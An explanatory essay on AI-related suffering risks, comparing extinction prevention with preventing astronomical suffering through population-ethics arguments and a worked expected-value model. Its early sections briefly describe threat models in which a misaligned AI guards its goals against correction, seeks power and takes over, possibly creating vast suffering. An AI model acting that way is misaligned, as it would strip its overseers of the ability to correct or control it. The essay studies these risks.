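# From preventing AI extinction to preventing astronomical suffering

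## Extinction, survival and futures worse than extinction

Suffering risks (s-risks) are risks of events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Most of the events that writers on the subject describe lie in the far future, and most involve advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The idea developed alongside the better-known idea of extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out. Many people who study the dangers of AI treat preventing extinction as the top priority. A smaller group agrees that AI could kill everyone but gives top priority to preventing futures in which vast numbers of beings exist and suffer. This change of priority adds a step to an argument that many people already find hard to accept, and it makes sense only in light of the earlier steps.

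### How AI could end humanity

The worry about extinction starts with the possibility that an AI system will be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives an early example, in which people ask a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, to solve a mathematical problem. The system turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. It need not be malicious to do this, because it has great power and a badly chosen goal that gives it no reason to leave people alone.

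Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* gives part of the reason people might be unable to correct the mistake. An AI agent judges its plans by its current goals, and a later version with different goals would serve those less well, so the agent will tend to make sure its later versions keep them. If the first system able to do this also beats its rivals and shuts out human interference, its goals could shape the world for a very long time. Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, argues that a capable planner also has a reason to acquire resources and influence, because they help with almost any goal.

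A more current argument concerns the AI companies' own safety plans. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to use AI systems more and more in their safety work. Checking everything those systems produce slows the work down, but if people stop checking, they may give the systems the power to take over. None of these arguments yields a probability of extinction, and critics dispute each of them, but together they explain how AI could cause human extinction without hating anyone.

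### Why longtermists count the loss so high

Extinction would kill billions of people, which is reason enough to prevent it. Longtermists, who hold that influencing the long-term future matters greatly and is feasible, also count the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people that could be. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, holds about 10¹³ stars. A mature civilisation might draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster would have room for about 10³⁸ simulated human lives every century. A stricter estimate counts only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, and still finds that each second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives.

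Bostrom argued that whether space settlement happens at all matters far more than how soon, because galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices might bring settlement forward by only years or decades. He estimated that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should make reducing that risk their chief aim.

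The conclusion depends on counting possible people. Bostrom considered the view that morality concerns only people who exist or will exist whatever we do. On that view, extinction is bad mainly because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each person alive. That makes it comparable in scale to poverty and disease, unless some people now living might survive long enough to benefit from the resources of space.

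It also depends on Bostrom's assumption that the future lives would be worth living. He called this assumption weak, because most people suppose that current lives are typically worthwhile and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably secure at least decent conditions. But if those 10³⁸ lives were miserable, the same arithmetic would give the size of a catastrophe.

### Existential risk and s-risk

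Bostrom's 2002 paper also introduced the central term of this literature, existential risk, which it defined as a risk where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The clause about potential covers many outcomes with survivors, such as a collapse from which technology never recovers or a world government that permanently halts progress. It also covers what Bostrom called "shrieks", in which an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In one shriek, a human mind running on a computer improves itself until it dominates everyone else, and the world comes to reflect its preferences. Bostrom remarked in passing that in the worst case such a world would be "worse than worthless".

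The definition does not reflect that remark. It counts both a dead universe and a universe full of agony as existential catastrophes because both lack the good things that might have existed. It covers every large shortfall from the best future, without separating out futures that are worse than nothing. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), called this grouping unfortunate because, on many moral views, extinction is not the worst thing that could happen. They also objected that people often say "existential risk" when they mean only extinction, which leaves the quality of the future out of the discussion.

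The term "s-risk" has been defined in two ways. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, gives the older definition, in which an s-risk threatens intense suffering on a scale "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Althaus and Gloor's current definition refers to suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the expected future suffering that present action could affect.

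The two definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose an event would cause a thousand times as much suffering as Earth has seen in its whole history. It is plainly an s-risk by the older definition. But if the future will probably contain a billion times as much suffering as Earth's past, and people could do something about all of it, the event amounts to a millionth of that suffering and would hardly be significant by the current definition. Because the current definition depends on a forecast of future suffering rather than the fixed amount in Earth's past, two people with different forecasts may disagree about whether the same event qualifies.

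According to ignoranceprior and colleagues, s-risks are a kind of existential risk because they too threaten to curtail humanity's potential. Althaus and Gloor offer a counterexample, a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Creating the unhappy beings is an s-risk because they outnumber the people now alive by a factor of more than a thousand trillion. But there are ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one, so civilisation has still realised nearly all of its potential. Althaus and Gloor conclude that the event is not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would have been even better had the 10²⁵ been happy too. The two categories therefore overlap, but neither contains the other.

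### Four kinds of future

With both terms in hand it is possible to sort long-term futures roughly by what they contain.

| Future | Contents | Existential catastrophe? | S-risk come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No sentient beings | Yes | No |
| Flourishing | Vast numbers of happy lives, little suffering | No | No |
| Mixed | Vast happiness alongside vast suffering | Not necessarily | Yes |
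| Dominated by suffering | Vast suffering, little to set against it | Yes | Yes |

Althaus and Gloor observe that public discussion of humanity's prospects tends to focus on the empty and the flourishing future and skip the other two. The borders between these futures are not sharp. People differ widely on the moral questions of how much misery a flourishing future can hold before it becomes a mixed one, and how much happiness would make up for that misery.

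Althaus and Gloor compare futures that mix great happiness with serious suffering to Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness rests on the misery of one child. Industrial technology is a real precedent, since it has plausibly raised the average quality of human life and also made factory farming possible. According to DiGiovanni, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and by 2020 the figure had reached about 70 billion. Tobias Baumann (2017), who writes on s-risks, stresses that hardly anyone wanted the animals to suffer; technical capacity and indifference were enough. This precedent doesn't show how likely a mixed future is, but it is evidence against assuming that a civilisation will automatically cause less suffering as it survives and grows richer.

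Where extinction fits in this scheme depends on its cause. If an asteroid wiped out all complex life, it would leave Earth empty and, as far as anyone knows, the space around it empty too. If a misaligned AI killed everyone, the AI would remain, and control over space and matter would help it achieve nearly any goal it had. Althaus and Gloor say it might build, among other things, fleets of worker robots, factories, machinery for colonising space, and supercomputers that simulate ancestral Earths for scientific purposes. If some of these structures could feel, the universe after humanity might contain far more experience than it does now, and an AI that gave no weight to suffering would have no reason to prevent it.

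Bostrom in effect allowed for this in 2002, since his catalogue lists a badly programmed superintelligence among both the sudden extinctions and the shrieks. ignoranceprior and colleagues distinguish more possibilities. A misaligned AI might wipe out humans and do nothing else morally significant, or it might wipe them out and then simulate many suffering alien civilisations. It might also keep humans alive as something like pets, which would limit their growth without causing immense suffering, or it might fill the universe with severe suffering while humanity persists in some form. So whether humans survive and whether vast suffering follows are separate questions.

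DiGiovanni acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer at all, and Althaus and Gloor grant that an indifferent AI might accidentally create happy minds as well as miserable ones. If machines cannot feel, a universe that an AI has filled with factories is as morally empty as one left bare by an asteroid. Despite these uncertainties, "extinction from AI" describes only what happens to human beings and leaves open what kind of future follows.

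### Where the idea comes from

Concern about astronomical suffering is about as old as the recent wave of work on AI risk. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (December 2011), Brian Tomasik argued that space colonisation was more likely to increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values shaped the process. Because many other people care a great deal about colonising space, he advised those who want to reduce suffering to let them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards. Althaus and Gloor, who credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term, published a case for giving s-risks priority in September 2016.

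The following year Max Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, introduced the subject to an audience new to it at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* made a more modest claim than its title, proposing that people might want to complement work against extinction with efforts to prevent very undesirable futures. Baumann wrote a short introduction to the subject the same year and a book, *Avoiding the Worst*, in 2022.

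Two small organisations work mainly on this. Daniel spoke for the Foundational Research Institute, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* now describes the organisation's goal as addressing worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which publishes Baumann's introduction, takes a broader approach that includes work on values and political institutions as well as technology.

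The habit of calling this concern a further step comes partly from a comparison Ajeya Cotra made when she worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. In the interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she compared following philosophical arguments to their conclusions with riding a train to "crazy town". At each stop the conclusions get stranger, and the passenger has to give up more of the other goals that had seemed worth pursuing. Some people get off before the stop where Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste makes existential risk the only thing that matters. Longtermists stay on, and Cotra added that "there may be further stops".

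The case for making astronomical suffering the top priority can be built from Bostrom's argument by keeping its enormous numbers and dropping the assumption that the lives in question would be good. Tomasik, however, addressed his essay to people who already wanted above all to reduce suffering, and they did not need the extinction argument to reach this priority.

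## The premises the step adds, with a worked calculation

People who come to s-risks by way of the extinction argument already accept that the long-term future matters enormously and that AI may decide how it goes. To put s-risks first they need two further claims, one about the importance of suffering and one about where most future suffering lies. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, set out the whole case in three premises, and DiGiovanni later used the same three. In outline they are:

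1. Longtermism: altruists should focus on the long-term future, because most of the beings they could affect will live then and because they can influence it for the better.
2. Suffering focus: among ways of improving the long-term future, reducing severe suffering deserves priority over goals such as ensuring survival or creating happiness. The grounds for this can be moral or practical.
3. Worst-case focus: the most effective way to reduce future suffering is to prevent the worst outcomes.

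The extinction argument shares the longtermist premise but not the other two. It relies instead on Bostrom's assumption that future lives would be worth living. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) point out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that caring about future beings does not obviously make preventing extinction a priority for someone unsure whether a future with humanity would be better than one without it.

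Even longtermism carries over only partly from the argument about extinction to the one about s-risks. DiGiovanni divides it into a moral claim, that future beings matter, and a practical claim, that people alive now can predictably help them. The moral claim is the same in both arguments, but the practical one is harder to establish for s-risks. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it makes a lasting difference without requiring a forecast of what later generations will do. Preventing suffering thousands of years from now requires finding something to change today that will still affect the outcome then. DiGiovanni suggests looking for states of the world that last for a very long time once entered, such as rule by an AI with fixed goals, and steering away from those more prone to s-risks. This requires only near-term forecasts, but someone still has to work out which lasting states are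 dangerous.

Baumann treats all three premises as matters of degree and accepts only a moderate version of each. He concludes that work on s-risks is valuable, but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work. Making s-risks the single top priority therefore requires stronger premises than Baumann, one of the main writers on the subject, accepts.

### Two ways to give suffering priority

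The moral basis for the second premise is the view that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. DiGiovanni illustrates this with two people considering an act that would cause one extra case of kidney stones and a thousand extra experiences of falling in love. One finds the act acceptable; the other does not, and so has a more suffering-focused ethics. They differ in their exchange rate, meaning how much happiness each requires to make up for a given amount of suffering. Some people hold that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering, so their exchange rate is in effect infinite.

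Baumann notes that longtermists could also arrive at a focus on s-risks without a high exchange rate, through the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy life is at best neutral. On this view, large happy populations in the future add little or nothing to the case for survival, while miserable populations still count against it.

The practical route doesn't require giving suffering special weight. People who weigh happiness and suffering equally could still prioritize suffering if their next year of work or next million dollars would prevent more suffering than it would create happiness. Baumann prefers comparing these effects to the more common approach of asking how much happiness and suffering the future will contain. The common approach can lead people to treat preventing extinction as the default. Even if the future contains far more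 happiness than suffering, there could be better opportunities to reduce suffering than to increase happiness.

### Why the worst outcomes might matter most

The worst-case premise is needed because someone could accept longtermism and the priority of suffering and still ignore s-risks, for instance by working towards a future in which nobody suffers. Baumann explains the premise with three possible futures: one with no severe suffering, one with about as much as now because factory farming and wild animal suffering continue, and one in which an s-risk comes true. People who focus on worst cases believe that moving from the second future to the third would add far more suffering than moving from the second to the first would remove, and that preventing the s-risk therefore matters more, even though it is less likely.

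Suppose, using invented numbers, that a future like the present contains 1 unit of suffering and has a 90 per cent chance of happening, while an s-risk future contains 1,000 units. Abolishing all the suffering in the first future would reduce expected suffering (the probability-weighted average across all possible futures) by 0.9 units. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the s-risk future to the first would reduce it by about 10 units. Baumann suspects that many people find this counterintuitive because going from 10 units to none feels more worthwhile than going from 100 to 90.

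DiGiovanni splits the premise into two conditions. The first is that a large share of expected suffering comes from a small number of factors that people can influence now. He uses mental illness to show how this could fail. If most cases have no common root cause, anyone trying to improve mental health has to choose among many treatments for different illnesses. The second condition is that moving from the worst futures to the median future would prevent many times more suffering than moving from the median future to one with no suffering.

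He gives two arguments for this second condition. First, technology and moral concern have both tended to advance, so future people may abolish familiar kinds of suffering without help from anyone today, and working on it now is less urgent. Second, even if present suffering continues indefinitely, a civilisation spread across space could produce far more. The first argument is less convincing for wild animals because, as DiGiovanni acknowledges, future people may not be willing to help them unless someone makes the case soon.

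*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) states the premise mathematically. One test it proposes is whether the worst 1 per cent of outcomes account for more than half of all expected suffering, which depends on how suffering is distributed across possible futures. If the amount of suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful actors cooperate and what they value, it will roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very bad outcomes. The tail lengthens as the parameter σ increases. The worst 1 per cent of futures account for about 9 per cent of expected suffering when σ is 1, about 37 per cent when it is 2, and about 75 per cent when it is 3. The share passes one half at a σ of roughly 2.3, where a future one standard deviation worse than the median, on the logarithmic scale, contains about ten times as much suffering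 as the median future.

Nobody knows the value of σ, so the essay compares other kinds of harm. Deaths in war have a long tail, which makes it plausible to concentrate on preventing the worst wars. Present-day suffering gives less support for concentrating on the worst cases, because industrial fishing and insect farming might rival factory farming, which people often call by far the largest source. The essay recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. It also warns that some futures may contain so much suffering because suffering is hard to prevent in them. In that case, altruists should work on other futures even if the worst ones contain most of the total suffering.

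The premise also fails if the worst outcomes are too improbable for their size to compensate. DiGiovanni says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* answers the worry about tiny probabilities by pointing out that vast suffering could come about in many independent ways, so the chance of at least one is higher than the chance of any particular one. Ten independent routes with a probability of 1 per cent each would have a combined chance of nearly 10 per cent. But if each had a probability of one in a million, the combined chance would be only about one in 100,000, so counting routes is of little use without some estimate of how likely each one is.

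### Buying lottery tickets

In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. A tiny portion of the tickets bring a utopia that almost everyone would welcome. Other good tickets bring vast happiness, possibly with some serious suffering, and the bad ones bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction means buying more tickets, often without improving them, whereas preventing s-risks means changing the tickets so that fewer bring astronomical suffering.

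Most of the expected happiness, they add, comes from a few unlikely futures that contain enormous amounts of it. The average future can therefore be very valuable even when the typical one is not. Whether reducing extinction risk is good depends on one's values. By Althaus and Gloor's rule, it is good only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering in the future is greater than one's exchange rate between the two.

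Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, uses the same two numbers to guide priorities. The further the expected ratio exceeds someone's exchange rate, the more that person should favour reducing extinction risk, and the further it falls below that rate, the more appealing work on s-risks becomes. He warns that this is simplistic, partly because it ignores how much anyone can achieve at either task. A small model can include this factor.

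### The calculation

Let H be the expected happiness and S the expected suffering if humanity survives, and let w be the exchange rate. The future with humanity in it is then worth H − wS. Suppose for now that extinction leaves nothing behind and so is worth zero. A project that lowers the probability of extinction by d is worth

d(H − wS).

This is positive only if H/S is greater than w, which is Althaus and Gloor's rule again.

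Now suppose that the same money and effort could instead reduce the suffering in a surviving future by a fraction e, leaving its happiness unchanged. This does good only if humanity survives, which has probability q, so the project is worth

q·e·w·S.

The two projects are equally good when the exchange rate w equals (H/S) × d/(d + qe). The extinction project is better below this break-even rate, and the suffering project is better above it.

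The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the formulas. Let H be 100 and S be 1, so the future is expected to contain a hundred times as much happiness as suffering. Let the probability of survival be 0.8. The extinction project lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, so d = 0.001. The suffering project removes 1 per cent of the suffering, so e = 0.01.

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally (w = 1) values the extinction project at 0.001 × 99 = 0.099 and the suffering project at 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, so preventing extinction is about twelve times better. The two projects are equally valuable at an exchange rate of about w = 11. At w = 50, the extinction project is worth 0.05 and the suffering project 0.4, so the order reverses, although survival is still good on balance, as it is up to w = 100. Many people's exchange rates might lie between 11 and 100, and they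 could therefore give s-risks priority without thinking that extinction would be an improvement.

Above 100, the extinction project has negative value in the model. Althaus and Gloor still urge suffering-focused people to cooperate closely with those who work on survival, because values differ and both sides gain from compromise.

Changing the inputs moves the break-even point a long way:

| Happiness per unit of suffering (H/S) | Share of suffering removed (e) | Break-even exchange rate (w) |
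|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | about 1.2 |
| 100 | 1% | about 11 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | about 111,000 |

The figure of a million to one in the last row comes from Althaus and Gloor, who consider it far too high but report that notable effective altruists gave them this estimate in private.

In this model, a difference in values can affect priorities in the same way as a difference in tractability or optimism. Someone with an exchange rate of 2, who is hardly suffering-focused, should put s-risks first if the project can remove a tenth of future suffering. Someone with an exchange rate of 10,000 should put extinction first if the future will contain a million times as much happiness as suffering and the project can remove only 1 per cent of the suffering. So we can't tell from a person's priority which of the three inputs led to it. A participant in Baumann's online question-and-answer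 session, *AMA*, reported that most of the suffering-focused effective altruists they knew agreed with others about the facts, including a small chance of vast happiness that dominates the expected value of the future on many moral views. If that impression is right, these people differ from other longtermists mainly over w.

The worst-case premise affects e. If four fifths of expected suffering comes from one avoidable outcome, reducing the probability of that outcome by an eightieth of its current value makes e equal 0.01. If expected suffering instead comes in equal parts from a hundred unrelated sources, reaching the same e requires eliminating one of them completely. A given e is therefore much easier to reach when most expected suffering comes from a few avoidable sources, provided that present action can affect them.

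### What the model leaves out

The exchange rate is less precise than it looks. Althaus doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units, so a value of w means little until someone specifies which experiences are being traded. He proposes asking people to imagine a new world in which 100 humans suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, and to say how many others would make the world worth creating. An answer of 10,000 would suggest an exchange rate of about 100 for lives of those two kinds, but the same person might give a very different answer about other experiences. In one of his examples, Anna demands many years of flourishing in return for one minute of torture but would accept a week of depression for a single hour of flourishing, so one number cannot represent both of her judgements. Views on which no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering fit only as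 a limiting case, in which w grows without bound and H stops mattering.

The model also treats the two projects as separate, though some work serves both. Althaus gives the example of international cooperation, which probably reduces both extinction risk and s-risks. But he thinks it implausible that any single intervention would be the most cost-effective way to reduce each of them, so people with limited resources still have to choose between the two aims.

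### When an AI remains after humanity

The assumption that extinction is worth zero fits an asteroid strike better than a takeover by a misaligned AI, because the AI would remain and might cause suffering. Some writers still apply it to AI. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats both human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as "roughly zero-value futures". Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), part of the same series, estimates the value of the future by multiplying the chance that we survive by how good things will be if we do.

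To drop the assumption, let A be the expected suffering in a future run by a misaligned AI, and suppose for simplicity that this future contains no happiness. It is then worth −wA instead of zero. Lowering the probability of takeover by d is worth

d(H − wS + wA).

If A is greater than S, preventing takeover is good at every exchange rate. Even someone who gave happiness no weight would want to prevent it, because an AI-run future would contain more suffering than a human one. If A is smaller than S, preventing takeover is good up to an exchange rate of H/(S − A). With the earlier numbers and A = 0.5, that limit is 200, twice the limit for an extinction that leaves nothing behind. People with strongly suffering-focused values can therefore have good reason to work against AI takeover even if their values give them little reason to work against other causes of extinction.

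Two complications could weaken this result. A misaligned AI might create some happy minds, and their happiness would have to be subtracted from H. Efforts to prevent takeover might also change S. DiGiovanni warns that attempts to give an AI human values could end in a near miss, an AI whose goals are close to human values but contain an error that makes it produce suffering. If a project made takeover less likely but near misses more likely, the added suffering from near misses could offset the benefit of preventing takeover.

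Even if preventing takeover has positive value, it may not be the best use of resources. Suppose that A is 10 and that AI takeover accounts for the whole 20 per cent chance that humanity does not survive. Lowering that chance by a tenth of a percentage point is then worth 0.1 + 0.009w. If the suffering project helps only in futures where humanity survives, it is worth 0.008w, and preventing takeover is better at every exchange rate. If the project also removes 1 per cent of the suffering in AI-run futures, it is worth 0.028w and becomes the better choice once w exceeds about 5. That is less than half the break-even rate of 11 in the original calculation, so a takeover that causes vast suffering can strengthen the case for both s-risk work and preventing the takeover. Which case it strengthens more depends on whether anyone can reduce suffering in a future that humans no longer control.

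## The case for the step from suffering-focused ethics

Several writers who put s-risks first, including Brian Tomasik, Lukas Gloor and Magnus Vinding, hold suffering-focused views, which give reducing suffering much more weight than creating happiness or other goods. Their case starts from ordinary judgements about particular sufferers.

### Why suffering might come first

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks readers to imagine walking past a house where someone is in torment that they could relieve at no risk to themselves. Hardly anything would seem more important than helping, and he writes that walking on would be "as ethically wrong as could be". He then asks whether it should matter who the victim is or how close the suffering is. If it doesn't, torment in a distant century has the same claim on us.

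Missing pleasure doesn't seem to have the same moral claim on us as suffering. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, a critic of suffering-focused views, traces this contrast to Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper wrote that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" for help, and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well.

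Vinding's example supports a high exchange rate less strongly than it seems to. The passer-by gives up almost nothing by going in, so people who weigh happiness and suffering equally would also say that he must. In a better test, relieving suffering would mean giving up a large amount of happiness. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) describes such a choice. One planet is empty and another has 1,000 miserable inhabitants. A traveller with time to visit only one could create 1,000,000 happy beings on the empty planet or give the 1,000 the means to live happily. Many people would help the 1,000, since nobody on the empty planet is missing anything.

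The judgement changes when the new lives would be bad. Most people would rather let 1,000 happy beings become miserable than create 1,000,000 miserable ones. Possible suffering therefore seems to count in full, unlike possible happiness. This is the procreation asymmetry again, and it matters here because nearly all the beings who would suffer in an s-risk do not exist yet.

This asymmetry is hard to build into a consistent theory. If creating a happy life is neutral, then having a very happy child seems no better than having a fairly happy one. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges the problem and notes that some philosophers, such as Jeff McMahan, have defended treating the creation of happy lives and miserable ones symmetrically.

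Another argument starts from Popper's claim that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates the reasoning with a person sitting in the shade at the beach, who decides that a swim is worth a painful walk over hot sand. If this person instead controlled a supercomputer able to create experiences, it could devote 10 per cent of its capacity to painful moments on hot sand and 90 per cent to happy moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation linking them. The person on the beach who feels the pain also gets the swim, but the painful moments in the computer bring no such benefit to whoever feels them, so it is unclear what it would mean to call them "worth it". The victims of an s-risk would likewise get nothing in return for their suffering, however many happy beings lived elsewhere.

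The Center adds a harsher choice between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual world. Some people would refuse the torture, and those who would accept it for themselves still face the question of whether they may accept it for somebody else. A person who took the bargain would want to call it off during the torture, but might be glad of it years later.

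If every moment of a life counts as a separate victim, this reasoning implies that the swimmer wrongs someone by crossing the sand, which few people will believe. The argument is more persuasive when it concerns extreme suffering and separate individuals, the cases that matter for s-risks.

In its last argument, the Center compares ten billion people with perfect lives to a civilisation a billion times larger whose members are often happy but also suffer, at times badly. Most people would probably prefer the smaller civilisation, although many would welcome doubling it if the new lives were perfect too. The Center infers that extra happiness matters less the more of it there already is, whereas another miserable life is just as bad however many there already are.

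At astronomical scale, this difference could determine whether a future is good or bad overall. The earlier example had 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. If, purely for illustration, happy lives add no value after the first 10²⁰, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy lives that count by 100,000 to one, so even someone with an exchange rate of 1 would think this future terrible. But any such cut-off looks arbitrary, as the Center concedes. A simple version would also make it bad to add an almost perfectly happy person to an already happy universe, because only that person's few small pains would count.

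### Four degrees of priority

People who accept some of these arguments can still disagree about how much priority suffering deserves. Ord distinguishes four views, all of which he calls forms of negative utilitarianism. They have different consequences for the step:

| View | What it holds | Consequence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Finite exchange rate | Suffering counts for more, but enough happiness can outweigh any amount of it | Depends on forecasts and on what people can change; survival may still be good on balance |
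| Lexical priority above a threshold | No amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain point | Preventing the worst suffering comes before any gain in happiness |
| Lexical priority for all suffering | No amount of happiness can outweigh even the slightest suffering | Happiness can only break ties |
| Absolute negative utilitarianism | Only suffering counts | Survival matters only through its effect on suffering |

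On a threshold view, the size of a happy future is irrelevant once extreme suffering is at stake, but this might not hold for every s-risk. If the threshold depends on how severe the suffering is, a future with trillions of mildly frustrated minds and no agony would fall below it, and their frustration would be weighed against happiness in the ordinary way.

Even absolute negative utilitarianism does not lead to s-risks without the longtermist and worst-case premises.

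The Center on Long-Term Risk says that most suffering-focused views are pluralistic, meaning that they include other values too. Someone can prioritize reducing suffering when choosing a cause and still believe in rights, promises and respect for other people's plans. The table leaves out these commitments, which matter when considering whether it could ever be right to end all life.

### Views on which nothing is positively good

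Some people give happiness no weight because they doubt that any experience has positive value. Gloor's version of this idea, tranquilism, holds that an experience is perfect if it contains no craving, meaning a conscious wish for the experience to be different. Under tranquilism, pleasure is useful because it removes boredom, discomfort and longing. A person deep in meditation or absorbed in music may feel no intense pleasure, but nothing is bothering them, so on this view their experience could not be better.

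The Center on Long-Term Risk tests the idea by imagining 1,000 Buddhist monks meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse and kill them in ten minutes. Nobody can save them, but pressing a button would release a harmless gas that makes them euphoric. Pressing it seems nice but hardly urgent, whereas turning the mild pain of 1,000 people into agony would be terrible. Critics can object that taking euphoria away from monks who already had it might seem bad. The Center replies that the monks would still be perfectly fine without it.

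Tranquilism is a theory about experiences, and it allows that people's life goals may matter too. The Center grants that a world of mere contentment would disappoint the reflective part of us, which wants love and achievement, and it leaves open how to combine tranquilism with such goals.

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) makes the stronger claim that positive well-being does not exist. He reports that he has never detected an experience of his own that deserved to be called above neutral, and that his main feeling at supposed peaks, such as major accomplishments, was relief. He thinks people who report positive experiences disagree with him about how to classify experiences, and he doesn't insist that they are introspecting badly. He is unsure what more anyone can say to settle the disagreement. His testimony is therefore unlikely to move readers who find joy obviously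 good. Ord thinks it would be crazy to say that happiness contributes nothing to how well someone's life goes.

Teo Ajantaival calls theories of this general type minimalist axiologies. An axiology ranks outcomes as better or worse, and a minimalist one ranks them only by how much of something bad they contain, such as suffering or unmet needs. Friendship and knowledge can still be very valuable on such a theory because of the bad things they prevent. In the earlier model, H is then zero, as it is for an absolute negative utilitarian, so preventing extinction is good only if more suffering would follow without humanity than with it.

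### Gloor's ranking of priorities

In 2018 Gloor worked out what these views imply for people who want to improve the long-term future. He called a value system "downside-focused" if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and "upside-focused" if it mainly recommends bringing about very good futures. So even someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would be downside-focused if the future looked bleak enough. Gloor's rough guess was that a view becomes downside-focused when it treats preventing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

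He compared four futures: astronomical suffering, life on Earth continuing as it is, a small paradise on Earth, and a paradise spread across many galaxies. For upside-focused people, the galactic paradise is far better than the other three, so reaching it matters most. For downside-focused people, the widest gap is between astronomical suffering and life as it is now, as in Baumann's comparison of three futures. Upside-focused people would place a flawed paradise, in which 1 per cent of lives are constant misery, near the top of the scale, while strongly downside-focused people would place it well towards the bottom.

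Gloor ranked s-risks above extinction because he thought human activity was unlikely to cause suffering on a cosmic scale unless humans or their machines spread into space, which extinction would usually prevent. He made an exception for AI, because a misaligned system might colonise space itself. He thought work on aligning AI with human values was probably good from a downside-focused perspective, though he worried about near misses.

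For other catastrophes, the comparison depends on what happens afterwards. Gloor thought it at least 80 per cent likely that a large-scale nuclear or biological disaster would only delay space colonisation, because survivors would rebuild. Preventing the disaster would then mostly affect which civilisation reached space, and he suspected that a rebuilt one would have worse values and more conflict. On balance he leaned, with little confidence, towards the view that preventing these disasters was slightly negative on downside-focused values alone. He later said that he felt least knowledgeable about this part of the argument. His case for prioritising s-risk reduction over creating utopia is more secure, because it depends only on downside-focused values and a realistic chance of very bad futures.

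Leaving happiness aside, Tomasik estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents. Humans might rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has found any. Stars could power vastly more computation than living things now use, and some of the minds created by that computation might suffer. In the Reducing Suffering essay *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik argues that people can lower the risk of dystopia, but never enough to justify colonisation.

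### Ord's objections

Ord wrote his essay in 2013 for friends in effective altruism who were drawn to negative utilitarianism. He asks them to picture a utopia without suffering that is about to lose almost all its joy, leaving its people with lives of muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian is indifferent to the loss, because neither world contains suffering. Letting happiness break ties avoids this problem. But if one inhabitant were about to prick a thumb on a rose thorn, anyone who gives all suffering lexical priority would have to reduce the whole world to muzak and potatoes to prevent it.

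A threshold avoids both cases, but Ord argues that it creates an implausible jump in value somewhere between a pinprick and agony. He raises the same doubt about units as Althaus against finite exchange rates, and concludes that such views appear incoherent. Benthamite, who makes short videos about ethics, responds by defining one unit of happiness as the happiness of the happiest possible brain made from a fixed number of particles, and one unit of suffering as the suffering of the most miserable possible brain made from the same number. Someone can then coherently hold that two units of happiness are needed to outweigh one of suffering, although the definition doesn't show that this is the right way to compare them.

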